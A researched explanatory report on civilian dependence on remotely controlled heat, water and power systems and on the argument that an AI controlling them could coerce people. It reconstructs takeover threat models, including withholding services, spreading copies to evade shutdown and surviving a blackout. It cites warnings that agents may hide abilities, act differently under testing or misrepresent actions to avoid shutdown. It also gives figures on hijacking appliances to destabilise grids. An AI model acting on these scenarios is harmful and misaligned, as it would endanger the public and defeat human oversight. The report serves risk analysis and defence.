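# Dependence on connected devices, remote shutdown of civilian services, and human resistance to AI control

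## How lighting, heat, water and power came to depend on remote commands

Lighting, heating, water supply and electricity increasingly depend on equipment that people can control remotely. A home thermostat may get its settings from the manufacturer's server, and operators in another town may control an unstaffed pumping station. Both are connected devices, meaning equipment that reports to, or takes commands from, a distant computer over a network. Any way to stop such a device or the service it delivers by remote command is a remote off switch, even if nobody built it for that purpose. For example, the ordinary command that sets a home's target temperature can effectively shut off its heating if someone uses it to set 5°C in January.

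This dependence raises the questions of whether an AI system could cut services to people who resist it, and whether people could cut off an AI without cutting off their own services. According to the leverage argument, an AI that controlled essential services could break human resistance by withholding them. The question of cutting off an AI arises in a loss of control, when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The remedy most people propose is to pull the plug. The more general term is containment, which means stopping a runaway AI by cutting the computers, networks or power it runs on. But data centres commonly draw on the same grids as hospitals and waterworks, so both questions depend on how these services take commands and what happens when the commands or the power stop.

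### The command path

Engineers use the term "operational technology" for the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its 2023 guide to securing such systems. A sensor measures a temperature, a pressure or a voltage. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator (a valve, a breaker, a switch, a motor) then makes it. These loops run continuously, in cycles of milliseconds to minutes, with no person involved.

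Remote control adds a longer path to the loop. An operator in a control centre, or a program on a manufacturer's server, sends a new set point or an "off" command. The command travels over a private cable, a radio link, a mobile phone connection or the public internet. The controller at the far end receives it and moves the switch or valve.

Much of this equipment began as ordinary machinery. According to NIST, information technology was added to existing physical systems as digital controls became cheaper and better and replaced mechanical ones. *Who controls the off switch?*, by Anderson and his Cambridge colleague Shailendra Fuloria, described how control engineers also moved from closed, proprietary networks to open internet ones to save money. The common industrial protocols could not check who had sent a message, so in principle anyone who could send messages to an actuator could operate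 it.

Energy companies also had commercial reasons to want remote control over customers' power use. Electricity costs utilities the most in the early evening, when many have to sell it at a regulated price below what they paid. Southern California Edison therefore offered customers a discount if they let it switch off their air conditioners for 40 minutes of each hour at peak times. According to Anderson, Hungarian households had a second meter for water and space heating, which gave them eight hours of cheap heat a day at times the utility chose. Householders got lower bills in exchange, and nobody intended these schemes as a means of coercion.

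When the owner of a connected home uses a phone to control a lamp or thermostat, the request usually goes to the manufacturer's server, possibly in another country, which sends a command back through the home's router. Whoever controls the server can send the same command without the owner. Commands can also reach some homes without going through the owner's phone, for instance through a smart meter with a switch inside it or through an inverter, the device that converts direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current used by the grid.

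District heating replaces the boilers in individual buildings with a central plant, which heats water and pumps it through insulated pipes under the streets. A heat exchanger in each building's basement transfers the heat to the radiators, and the cooled water returns to the plant. Operators in a control room send commands to the plant's burners and pumps, and often to a small controller in each basement, which opens or closes a valve according to the weather. Many of these plants are combined heat and power plants, which also generate electricity. In December 2025, attackers tried to sabotage one such plant in Poland that supplied heat to nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer-emergency team.

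A waterworks draws water from a river, lake or well and treats it in several stages. According to the US Department of Homeland Security's *Sector Resilience Report* (2014), staff treat surface water by adding chemicals that make fine dirt clump together, letting the clumps settle, filtering the water, and disinfecting it. The water stays in a closed tank while the disinfectant works, then flows through the mains to smaller storage tanks and to taps. Commands go from the control room to the dosing equipment, the pumps and the valves. A wrong command can stop the flow, or let it continue with too much or too little of a chemical in the water.

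An electricity grid uses the same arrangement across a whole country. Control centres collect readings from distant substations and send back instructions to open or close breakers. In Poland, each large wind or solar farm feeds the grid through its own substation, where a controller sends data to the regional grid operator and receives commands from it. CERT Polska notes that these substations are typically unmanned, with remote access for maintenance. This is practical for a network with hundreds of sites, but someone has to drive out when a repair must be done by hand.

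### Three ways to lose a boiler

A household gas boiler with an internet thermostat shows the different ways a service can fail. Suppose the boiler shuts off on a cold evening.

A connected boiler that stops heating a house may be working as designed, having carried out an off command from somebody with access to the manufacturer's server. In that case, an "on" command brings the heat back within minutes, and so may a button on the boiler, if the manufacturer fitted one that overrides the network. Whether the household can restore the heat depends on who can send commands and whether a person at the boiler can overrule them.

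A boiler can lose its connection because the broadband fails or the manufacturer closes down its server. Whether it keeps heating the house depends on how engineers designed the system. Some thermostats store the heating schedule in their own memory and keep the house warm, though the owner can no longer adjust it remotely. If the schedule is stored on the server instead, the burner receives no instruction to heat and stays off. The ability to keep working safely when the network connection or the remote controller is lost is called local fallback, and two boilers that look identical in a showroom can differ completely in it.

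In the worst case, a faulty or malicious update damages the boiler's software so that the control board cannot start. The boiler then cannot receive commands, even if its connection is restored. A technician has to bring a new board or a clean copy of the program.

These losses also occur together. In the Polish attacks, intruders damaged the software of controllers at wind and solar farms. At least 30 of the farms lost contact with their grid operators, who could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating electricity throughout. CERT Polska also found that some protection devices, which detect and isolate electrical faults, had shut down and could not restart.

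### Why supply has to match demand

Unlike water, which can sit in a tank, electricity cannot be stored in useful amounts in the wires of a grid, so generators have to match what customers are drawing from second to second. Grid frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles, indicates whether the two are in balance. It is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in the United States. In a conventional grid, the frequency depends on how fast the generators spin, and they all turn in step, as if chains linked their shafts.

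*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens when a large power station fails without warning. Customers keep drawing the same power, and for a few seconds the missing energy comes from the motion of the remaining generators. The generators slow down, and the frequency falls. The energy stored in these spinning machines, called inertia, slows the fall and gives the other power stations time to detect the change and open their valves.

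If they cannot respond fast enough, the last resort is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers, automatically or by order, to save the rest of the grid. In most of the United States this begins automatically when frequency drops below 59.5 cycles a second, less than 1 per cent below normal. Excess supply raises the frequency, and in the western United States generators start to disconnect if it passes 60.5. So a command that switches off many heaters at once disturbs the grid much as losing a power station does, except that it raises the frequency instead of lowering it.

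Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters and add no inertia of their own. Denholm and colleagues do not see this as a serious obstacle to building more of them, because an inverter's electronics can respond far faster than the valves of a steam plant. Others are more concerned. In *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*, an early analysis of public data on the blackout that struck Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) pointed to the low inertia of the Spanish system, which was then running mostly on sun and wind. The official inquiry reached a different diagnosis.

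The problem was excessive voltage, the electrical pressure in the lines. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, voltage in Spain rose until generators disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection pushed it higher. ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology (2025) puts the first losses of generation at 12:32:57 and the complete collapse at 12:33:24. Automatic load shedding started in those 27 seconds but could not help, because cutting off customers makes up for a shortage of generation and does not lower excessive voltage. Spain had equipment for lowering voltage, but operators had to connect it manually, and about two-fifths of its capacity was still unconnected when the grid collapsed. Much of a large grid is automatic because it can fail faster than people can respond.

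### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, because it runs their pumps, fans and control systems. After a total collapse, engineers therefore begin with the few plants that can start alone, usually hydroelectric stations or gas and diesel units, in what they call a black start. They use one to energise a stretch of line, connect some customers and start another plant, then connect more customers. Desmarais (2025), in *How engineers managed to get the power back on*, quotes a warning from the European industry association Eurelectric that the grid can go down again unless each addition of supply closely matches the demand added with it.

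Spain and Portugal had good conditions for restarting their grids. The weather was mild, the lines were intact, and the neighbouring countries still had power. A line from France was live again within 11 minutes and one from Morocco within about half an hour. France later supplied up to 2 gigawatts. Even so, the two Portuguese plants capable of a black start failed at their first attempts and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, according to ENTSO-E. Spain's nuclear reactors could not help because they had shut down safely and needed emergency generators for their own cooling. Linnert and colleagues report that 51 per cent of Spanish demand had been restored by about 23:00, more than ten hours after the collapse. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported 99.95 per cent by seven the next morning.

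Great Britain plans for a slower restoration. Under NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard*, the national system operator must be able, by 31 December 2026, to restore 60 per cent of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. A power station under contract to begin the restart must start without outside power and energise part of the network within two hours of NESO's instruction. No one knows how well this would work, because Great Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power, according to the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*.

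Any plan to stop an AI by switching off the grid has to account for these restoration times, which depend on cooperative operators and working control systems. Spain could also draw power from neighbouring grids that were still running, but a shutdown wide enough to stop an AI running in several countries might leave none.

### Why water and heat follow electricity down

A gas boiler needs electricity for its pump, fan, ignition and controls, so a power cut stops it even if the gas supply is intact. District heating has the same weakness on a larger scale, because a plant with fuel and hot water still needs pumps to deliver the heat. When the heating stops, buildings cool over hours or days, depending on their insulation and the weather.

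Waterworks depend on power just as heavily. DHS concluded from its inspections that a treatment plant without backup generation cannot operate at all when the outside supply fails. However, 87 per cent of the water plants and 88 per cent of the wastewater plants it assessed had an alternative source, and generators typically kept the loss of operations to a third or less for seven days without refuelling. The assessments covered American sites between 2011 and 2014. They were voluntary, so the average plant may be less well prepared.

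Storage delays the effect further. The tanks in a distribution system typically hold two to five days' supply, though in a tall building that relies on an electric pump, the upper floors lose water as soon as the pump stops. Once pressure in the mains falls, ground water or flood water can seep in through damaged pipes. After storms, this often leads to orders to boil water, according to *Drinking Water Systems*, a fact sheet from the US disaster agency FEMA. Households that have also lost power or gas may be unable to do so.

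Electricity also depends on water and telecommunications. Of the generating plants that DHS surveyed, 82 per cent relied on water. In an example from NIST, a radio network fails and operators can no longer see or control part of the grid. As a result, a generator goes offline, then a substation, and finally water plants across a wide area lose power. Restarting the grid also requires communications, because engineers at many sites have to coordinate every step over telephone and data links that need power themselves.

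### Shared faults and working by hand

The harm a remote off switch can do depends on how many devices it reaches. Repair firms can routinely deal with a hundred boilers that have unrelated faults in a week. If one bad update disables them all, that is a common-cause failure, in which many devices fail at once because they share a maker, a program, a password or a server. Passwords were the weak point in Poland, where CERT Polska described the reuse of the same accounts and passwords across many energy sites as common practice. A common-cause failure can also happen without an attacker, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The British government has now added a mass outage of that type to its list of national risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber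 Warnings*.

A single cause that disables many devices matters most when the damage needs repair in person. In an invented but plausible example, 100,000 boilers have dead control boards, and 500 technicians can each fix six a day. The last household waits 33 days. If the boilers had only received an off command, the manufacturer could have reversed it in an afternoon, provided it still controlled its own server.

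Local fallback reduces the harm from a lost connection, and a switch on the device that overrides the network reduces the harm from a hostile command. A further safeguard is to run equipment by hand, on site, without the remote control system. NIST recommends designing systems to step down from full automation to an emergency mode with operators more closely involved, and then to no automation. Manual operation requires valves with handwheels and enough people who know how to operate them and can reach the site. DHS warned in 2014 that a water utility facing several disruptions at once might not have the staff to deal with them by hand.

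## The argument that control of essential services would let an AI overcome resistance

The leverage argument begins with a conflict. People try to stop, restrict or replace an AI system that controls their heat, water and electricity, and the system cuts those services until they give up. No single author states the argument whole. The following version reconstructs it from writers who defend or attack parts of it:

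1. People will give AI systems control of essential services, or AI systems could seize it.
2. An AI with that control could stop enough services at once.
3. People could not restore the services by hand in time.
4. The hardship would end their resistance.
5. The AI could survive the outage itself.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. In practice, the premises depend on one another. A more capable AI would be better at seizing controls, stopping many services together and keeping itself running. A wider outage would be harder for people to repair, but also more likely to reach the AI's own computers.

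To coerce people rather than just harm them, an AI would have to leave some of them alive to obey. It would also have to be able to turn the services back on, because people gain nothing by giving in to an opponent who cannot end the outage. A reversible off command would therefore work better than an update that ruins the control boards. But a shutdown could kill people even if it failed to overcome resistance, for example if an AI stopped the heating in a cold week and nobody could restart it.

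Researchers can study the three middle premises without waiting for a more capable AI. Grid models, device tests and records of real attacks indicate how much an intruder could stop at once. Past outages, staffing figures and response plans help show how quickly people can restore services by hand. The closest evidence on whether hardship ends resistance comes from studies of coercion by governments and armies that cut civilians off from supplies. The premises about control and survival depend more on AI systems and machinery that nobody has built yet, so writers mostly defend them by argument.

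### Handing over the controls

*Takeover Not Required* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay by Duncan Sabien, makes the most direct case that AI systems will end up running essential services. MIRI campaigns to stop AI development before systems become too powerful to control. Sabien argues that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in every intellectual ability, would not have to seize the power grid or the financial system because people would already have enthusiastically handed them over.

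Sabien's argument starts with the money AI can save. In 2016 Google used an AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy needed for cooling its servers by 40 per cent. Such a saving is a bonus at first, but engineers soon design new systems around it. Organisations also tend to pick the best AI they can find or afford, and AI makes it cheaper to switch suppliers, so the most capable system tends to spread furthest. He concludes that if an AI ever becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone, it will probably already run much of the economy and infrastructure.

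To explain why caution would not prevent this, Sabien imagines two investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team study every recommendation before acting on it, while its rival follows the AI without review. Once the AI reliably outperforms human traders, the rival earns far more because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. He expects people who insist on understanding their AI to be outcompeted in other fields too.

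Each improvement makes it harder to go back. If a hospital adopts an AI and saves 200 lives a week instead of 100, removing the AI means letting 100 more patients die each week. Sabien also doubts that governments could coordinate a mass shutdown with their current institutions.

Day trading is a favourable example for Sabien's argument, since speed earns money directly and a mistake costs mainly money. A waterworks usually has no competitor in its town, so households cannot leave it for a utility with a faster AI, and it does not go bankrupt if it pays operators to check the AI's work. Competition is stronger among the makers of thermostats, batteries and inverters, and among companies that earn money by adjusting customers' demand. Many of the remote off switches in private homes belong to these businesses, so the argument applies better to a thermostat maker's server than to a waterworks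 control room.

The gains also vary by task. The research organisation RAND tested three uses of AI in a model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, described in *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. Automatic adjustment of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. Moving demand to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until evening, improved reserves but hardly changed prices. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. The largest benefit therefore came from giving an AI direct control of heating in people's workplaces.

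RAND's researchers also ran thousands of simulations of a power grid shared by several operators. As they gave AI to more of the operators, the whole grid began to perform worse. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to their moves. RAND presents this as a risk of adoption, but it could also speed up adoption, because an operator that cannot follow its neighbours' decisions has a reason to buy the same tools.

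### Seizing them

An AI might also take control that nobody gave it. Holden Karnofsky defends a broader version of this claim in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks who would win if AIs coordinated with one another and turned against people, leaving aside why they would do so.

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, which does not require superintelligence, and estimates how many copies its developer could run. In his example, creating the system takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The hardware used to create it could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That equals the work of some 300 million people for one year, roughly 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware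 and find ways to run more efficiently, which would allow still more copies to run.

Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous even without bodies. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, which he says should worry people. Such a population could get people on Earth to act for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and it could operate robots remotely. He also suggests that AIs might infiltrate computer systems so thoroughly that they could disable or control most other people's equipment.

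That last possibility would amount to seizing remote off switches on a vast scale. In Karnofsky's account, though, the AIs win by building up more money, machines and weapons than the rest of the world. He does not argue that people would surrender for lack of heat or water, so his essay supports the premises about control and survival but leaves the one about hardship open. He also acknowledges that his figures are rough, and even a large number of remote workers could not physically repair a transformer.

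For the narrower task of switching services off, numbers may matter less than access. The intruders in Poland reached dozens of energy sites without an army. AI agents, which plan and take actions with little supervision, could open another way in. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with agencies in four other countries, gives an invented example. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and grants it wide access for convenience. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and inherits all of the agent's permissions, so the attacker's actions look legitimate in the records. If an agent could open breakers or change set points, an attacker who gained its permissions could do so too, whether the attacker was a person or another AI.

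### What utilities let AI do

One reply to both routes is that utilities are slow, regulated and used to keeping people in charge, a habit that official advice supports. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in six other countries, recommends that utilities limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. It also recommends that utilities be able to return any process to conventional automation or manual operation and that, where possible, they send data out to the AI rather than give it a permanent connection into the control network. It says that language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology.

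According to CISA, existing uses mostly fit this pattern. Utilities typically use predictive models near the pumps and breakers, to estimate when a machine will need maintenance or to warn of an unusual reading. They typically use language models in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the control network. Some modern controllers closer to the equipment are exceptions, running small models that balance loads or keep a process in a safe state.

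The Australian centre and its partners are stricter about agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They also say that a person should approve any high-impact action, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

Utilities describe their own practice in similar terms. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a source of recommendations for human operators. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that Duke Energy, a large American utility, uses AI agents to prepare studies of new connections to its grid. The agents have cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours, but engineers make all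 the final decisions. In Germany, the Fraunhofer research institute IOSB-AST has developed an agent for grid control rooms. In pilot projects, the agent can only read data, according to Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*.

At present, AI mostly advises the people who run essential services, though how long this will last is less certain. CISA's guidance is voluntary, and the agencies wrote it because companies were already adopting the technology. By May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners observed that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure". The US standards agency is preparing further guidance, which Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, expect to give operators more confidence to deploy agents, such as those that respond to cyberattacks on their own.

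The US Department of Energy is also funding research on using AI to run the grid. Several of the 278 AI research projects it announced in July 2026 are on this subject, including a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory argued at the announcement that operators examine only a handful of possible futures for the grid when there may be billions. He said AI models could complete some studies up to a thousand times faster.

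A gain of that size can weaken human approval, even where it is still required. An operator can carefully check one recommendation an hour, but not one a second. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. The person in charge may then approve decisions with no real way to judge them, much like the second of Sabien's investment firms. This can happen without anyone deciding to hand over control.

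Permissions can also widen without much notice. Haufe contrasts the read-only agent in the control room with a planning pilot at another German grid company, where AI reads documents and writes the results into the planning data. The planning AI has more power to change things, even though planning sounds like the safer setting. At the next stage, the model would choose the necessary step and carry it out within set limits, without fresh approval. AI can also arrive through suppliers. CISA notes that some industrial devices now have it built in and may need an internet connection to work, and recommends contracts that let the operator switch the AI features off.

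Poor records are slowing utilities' adoption of AI for now, because utilities hesitate to extend systems they cannot audit. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert explains that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Poor records would also make it hard to notice an AI, or someone controlling it, preparing to misuse its access. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited "growing dependency" as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

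Dependence on AI matters even if people make all the final decisions. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A utility could keep a person in charge of every decision and still, after ten years, employ few people who can run the plant without AI. That would make it harder to restore services by hand, whether an AI or a person had cut them off.

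### How capable current systems are

Utilities are adopting AI, but guidance issued by CISA and its partners in December 2025 warned that AI might not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own in industrial settings, and that it could give operators plausible but false information. An AI with these weaknesses could cause an outage by mistake, but it would probably struggle to run services selectively for weeks while bargaining with the people it had cut off.

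Five months later, ASD's ACSC and its partners warned about deception as well as error. They noted that some AI systems have shown they can give false information or hide their abilities, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. Agents may also behave differently during testing. This matters for the first premise because a utility that relies on tests to decide how much control to give an agent could trust it too much.

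### Whether the AI would survive its own blackout

An AI that controlled essential services would still run on chips that need electricity, cooling and, eventually, replacement. The research group AI Impacts bases an objection on this dependence in its post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI, or transformative AI, means AI powerful enough to reshape society). The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would probably lose as well in such a case.

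An AI that killed the people who run power plants, replace broken parts and make the replacements would destroy what kept it running. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Only a few companies can carry out each step, and much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and passed on by engineers working together.

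AI Impacts accepts that an AI might learn to do all this work itself, but argues that it could be confident of this only after practising. People would find it much easier to notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than to notice that it was lying about its goals. The AI could instead try to force or persuade the existing workers to carry on, but there are many of them, in many countries. An AI might also not care about its own survival, but AI Impacts replies that such an AI probably has no long-term goals, which weakens the usual reason for expecting it to seize power.

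This objection applies only partly to the leverage argument, because an AI that wants obedience would keep people alive. But a power cut would threaten the AI much sooner than a shortage of chips would, since a data centre that loses its power supply can run only until its batteries and backup fuel are gone. The AI would also be coercing some of the people it depended on, such as plant operators, line crews and suppliers of spare parts, who could refuse to work. Each side could then withhold something essential from the other, and the outcome would depend on which could hold out longer.

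An AI could improve its position by waiting. Readers discussing the post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that an AI able to kill everyone at once would presumably have secured its independence first. It might wait until automated industry could support it for years while it learned to make repairs. AI Impacts concedes that robots as capable as human hands would greatly reduce the AI's risk, but adds that hands alone would not give it a technician's skills. Karnofsky also expects hostile AIs to behave well for a long time while their numbers and resources grow. However, waiting also gives people time to discover the AI's intentions, install safeguards or replace it with another model.

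A selective outage, which would require less patience, could cut off the districts that resisted the AI and spare the data centres, the power stations and the workers who served them. Grid operators already choose which customers to disconnect when they shed load. But a large, sudden cut could destabilise the grid that the data centres share with everyone else. The more the AI narrowed the outage to protect itself, the easier it would be for people to endure, because more help would be available nearby. Crews from the next district would still have fuel and working telephones, and people with cold homes could move in with relatives whose heating worked.

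Data centres with their own power plants would free the AI from this trade-off for a while. If the public grid collapsed, a site with gas turbines could keep running as long as gas still reached it. But the pipeline, turbines and cooling system would need maintenance, and people could find the site and cut off its fuel. Karnofsky suggests that an AI could make this harder by spreading copies of itself across several locations, some of them underground or on other people's servers, and having human allies rent the property in their own names. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a very large number of AIs. Even so, the AI would depend on outside supplies until machines or loyal people could provide everything it used.

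Whether an AI would attempt a takeover also depends on whether it expects to survive. The essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that an AI would attempt one only if it saw a realistic chance of success, and that it would judge its chances reasonably well. Under these assumptions, depending on human workers would both weaken an AI and deter it from trying.

The deterrent fails if the AI misjudges its position. One LessWrong reader compared this danger to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In the reader's scenario, a fairly weak AI takes over enough computers, communications and power to cause a disaster, without thinking through what happens next. Later it needs maintenance and tries to telephone the people who could do it, but no one is there to answer and the telephone no longer works.

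## What grid models say about switching off many devices at once

The leverage argument requires an AI to stop many services at once. It might do this by using connected devices to bring down the grid, which would also cut off people who own no such devices. *BlackIoT* (2018), by Soltan, Mittal and Poor of Princeton University, explains why this might work. Grid operators plan each day assuming that demand is predictable, because millions of households do not act in unison, but devices that obey a single command could.

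Switching off many devices at once lowers the grid frequency if they supply power, as solar inverters do, and raises it if they draw power, as heaters, air conditioners and car chargers do. A remote connection that can switch a heater off can usually switch it on too, and switching on many heaters at once lowers the frequency. Researchers call manipulating demand in either direction a load-altering attack, and they have mostly modelled sudden increases.

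### How fast the frequency moves

A simple formula gives the speed of the first movement. Engineers describe a generator's inertia by a constant, H, which is the number of seconds for which it could deliver its full rated power from the energy of its spinning parts alone. If the connected generators have a total rating of S, they store energy equal to H × S. When the grid suddenly loses an amount of generation ΔP, that store starts to drain, and the frequency falls from its normal value f0 at this rate:

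rate of change = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

The 2 is there because a spinning object's energy grows with the square of its speed, so slowing down by 1 per cent releases about 2 per cent of its energy. If the grid loses demand instead, the frequency rises at the same rate.

Suppose a grid running at 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles a second) loses 3 gigawatts (GW) of generation. The values of S and H used here are illustrative. On a continental grid with S = 300 GW and H = 5 seconds, the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 3 / (2 × 5 × 300), or 0.05 Hz per second. On a smaller grid with S = 30 GW and H = 3 seconds, it starts to fall at about 0.83 Hz per second. If these rates continued, the frequency would drop by 1 Hz in 20 seconds on the large grid and in 1.2 seconds on the small one.

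The small grid in this example stores 90 gigajoules, close to the minimum in Great Britain. The system operator there aims to keep at least 96 gigajoules, down from 140 in 2022, according to Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*. Britain is also relaxing its limit on how fast the frequency may change, from 0.125 Hz per second to 0.5, and to 1 in some places. A fall of 0.83 Hz per second would still exceed the 0.5 limit.

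The formula is accurate only for the first moment. *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Sthapit and colleagues, 2021) adds terms for the generators' automatic controls and for damping. These terms are zero at normal frequency and grow as the frequency moves away from normal, so they slow the fall.

To switch off 3 GW, someone would have to command 1.5 million running appliances that use 2 kilowatts (kW) each, or 600,000 rooftop solar systems that are producing 5 kW each. If only a third of the 2 kW heaters in a region are on, an attacker would need control of 4.5 million of them to remove 3 GW of demand. Rooftop solar systems produce their full output only in strong sun, and nothing at night.

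### What reserves and load shedding do

Power stations normally hold some capacity back. When the frequency drops, automatic controls start to raise the generators' output within seconds, which stops the fall. Soltan and colleagues describe a slower set of controls that then brings in extra generators over several minutes to return the frequency to normal.

Grid operators must keep enough power in reserve to survive the failure of any one large component, a rule known as N-1. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) puts this reserve at a minimum of 2.7 GW in Texas, enough to cover two nuclear units failing together. An attack that changes electricity demand by less than the reserve should affect the grid much as an ordinary breakdown would.

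If the reserves are too small or too slow, load shedding starts. The Texas settings that Huang and colleagues used cut 5 per cent of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz, a further 10 per cent at 58.9 Hz and another 10 per cent at 58.3 Hz. Utilities choose in advance which districts will lose power, and they leave out hospitals and other critical customers. These cuts happen before the frequency falls so low that generators disconnect to avoid damage, which would make the shortage worse.

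Load shedding cannot help when the frequency rises, so generators reduce their output and some disconnect. This can restore the balance, but if too many generators disconnect at once, the surplus turns into a shortage.

### The dispute over hijacked appliances

Soltan and colleagues found that attacks through household appliances could cause local outages and, at worst, large blackouts. They used two models because they knew of no large real grid with data that academics could use to study frequency. One, a standard simplified model of the western United States grid, had nine nodes (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and only 315 megawatts of demand. When demand in this model suddenly rose by about 30 per cent, every generator disconnected and the grid shut down within 10 seconds. A sudden fall of about 20 per cent had the same result. An attacker could cause the increase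 by switching on 90,000 air conditioners of 1 kilowatt each, or 18,000 electric water heaters.

The other model represented the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, when demand was 21 GW. The researchers used it to study overloaded lines. They raised demand by 1 per cent, the equivalent of switching on 210,000 air conditioners. Some lines overloaded and disconnected, their power moved to other lines, and those failed in turn. By the end, 263 lines had failed and 86 per cent of demand was not being met.

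Huang and colleagues replied that the grid's protections would prevent most of this. They repeated the nine-node test with a 15 per cent rise in demand. Without load shedding, all the generators disconnected, but when load shedding cut 15 per cent of demand, they all kept running.

Huang and colleagues also objected that the Polish simulation removed any line as soon as the power on it exceeded the rated limit. A real line heats up and sags, and its protection waits before disconnecting it, for longer if the overload is slight. They were surprised that a 1 per cent rise in demand could cause a cascade at all, and suggested that the modelled grid did not meet the N-1 rule. Soltan and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that a rise in demand across the country affects different lines from the loss of one power station, so a grid that is ready for a breakdown may not be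 ready for an attack. Huang and colleagues accepted that the flows would differ, but thought such a small, widely spread increase was unlikely to do serious harm.

They then modelled a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 GW of demand. The grid's operator asked them not to name it.

| Sudden change in demand | 1 kW air conditioners needed | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
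| Up 1% | About 822,000 | Frequency dipped from 60 to 59.875 Hz, and no protection acted |
| Up 10% | More than 8 million | Load shedding cut 5% of demand after 2.5 seconds, and the frequency steadied |
| Up 30% | About 24 million | Load shedding cut 25% of demand in three steps; regions drifted to different frequencies, but no generators disconnected |
| Down 30% | About 24 million | Generators providing 25% of supply disconnected, and the frequency returned to about 60 Hz |

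None of these cases ended in a general blackout, but some would still have hurt many people. Cutting 5 per cent of demand on this grid means disconnecting customers who together use about 4 GW. A grid whose regions have separated is also more vulnerable to the next fault.

Another of their tests is less reassuring than they suggest. They raised demand by 10 per cent and then lowered it by about twice as much, trying to push the frequency past the generators' upper limit. It settled at 61.7 Hz, just below the 61.8 Hz at which generators disconnect immediately. But under the same settings, generators also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 Hz, so operators would have had about half a minute to bring the frequency down.

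Huang and colleagues assumed that the hijacked devices were spread evenly across the grid. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) also tested uneven distributions, using a standard 39-node model of the New England grid with more kinds of protection than either earlier study included. Evenly spread attacks succeeded no more than about 4 per cent of the time, even with 500,000 devices. This supports Huang and colleagues' findings, though Cardenas worked on both that paper and *MaDIoT 2.0*.

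Better-aimed attacks often succeeded. The attacker in this test controlled 150,000 devices of 3 kW each, or about 8 per cent of the model's demand, and used only some of them at a time. In the case shown in detail, voltage collapsed within seconds and a blackout followed about ten seconds after the attack. Load shedding failed because it cut demand evenly across the grid, while the shortage was in one area. Giving the attacker more than 150,000 devices made little difference.

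Shekari and colleagues also found that the attacks succeeded much less often when they changed load shedding to start where the voltage was falling fastest. The revised scheme also handled the ordinary faults they simulated, though they want more testing before anyone relies on it.

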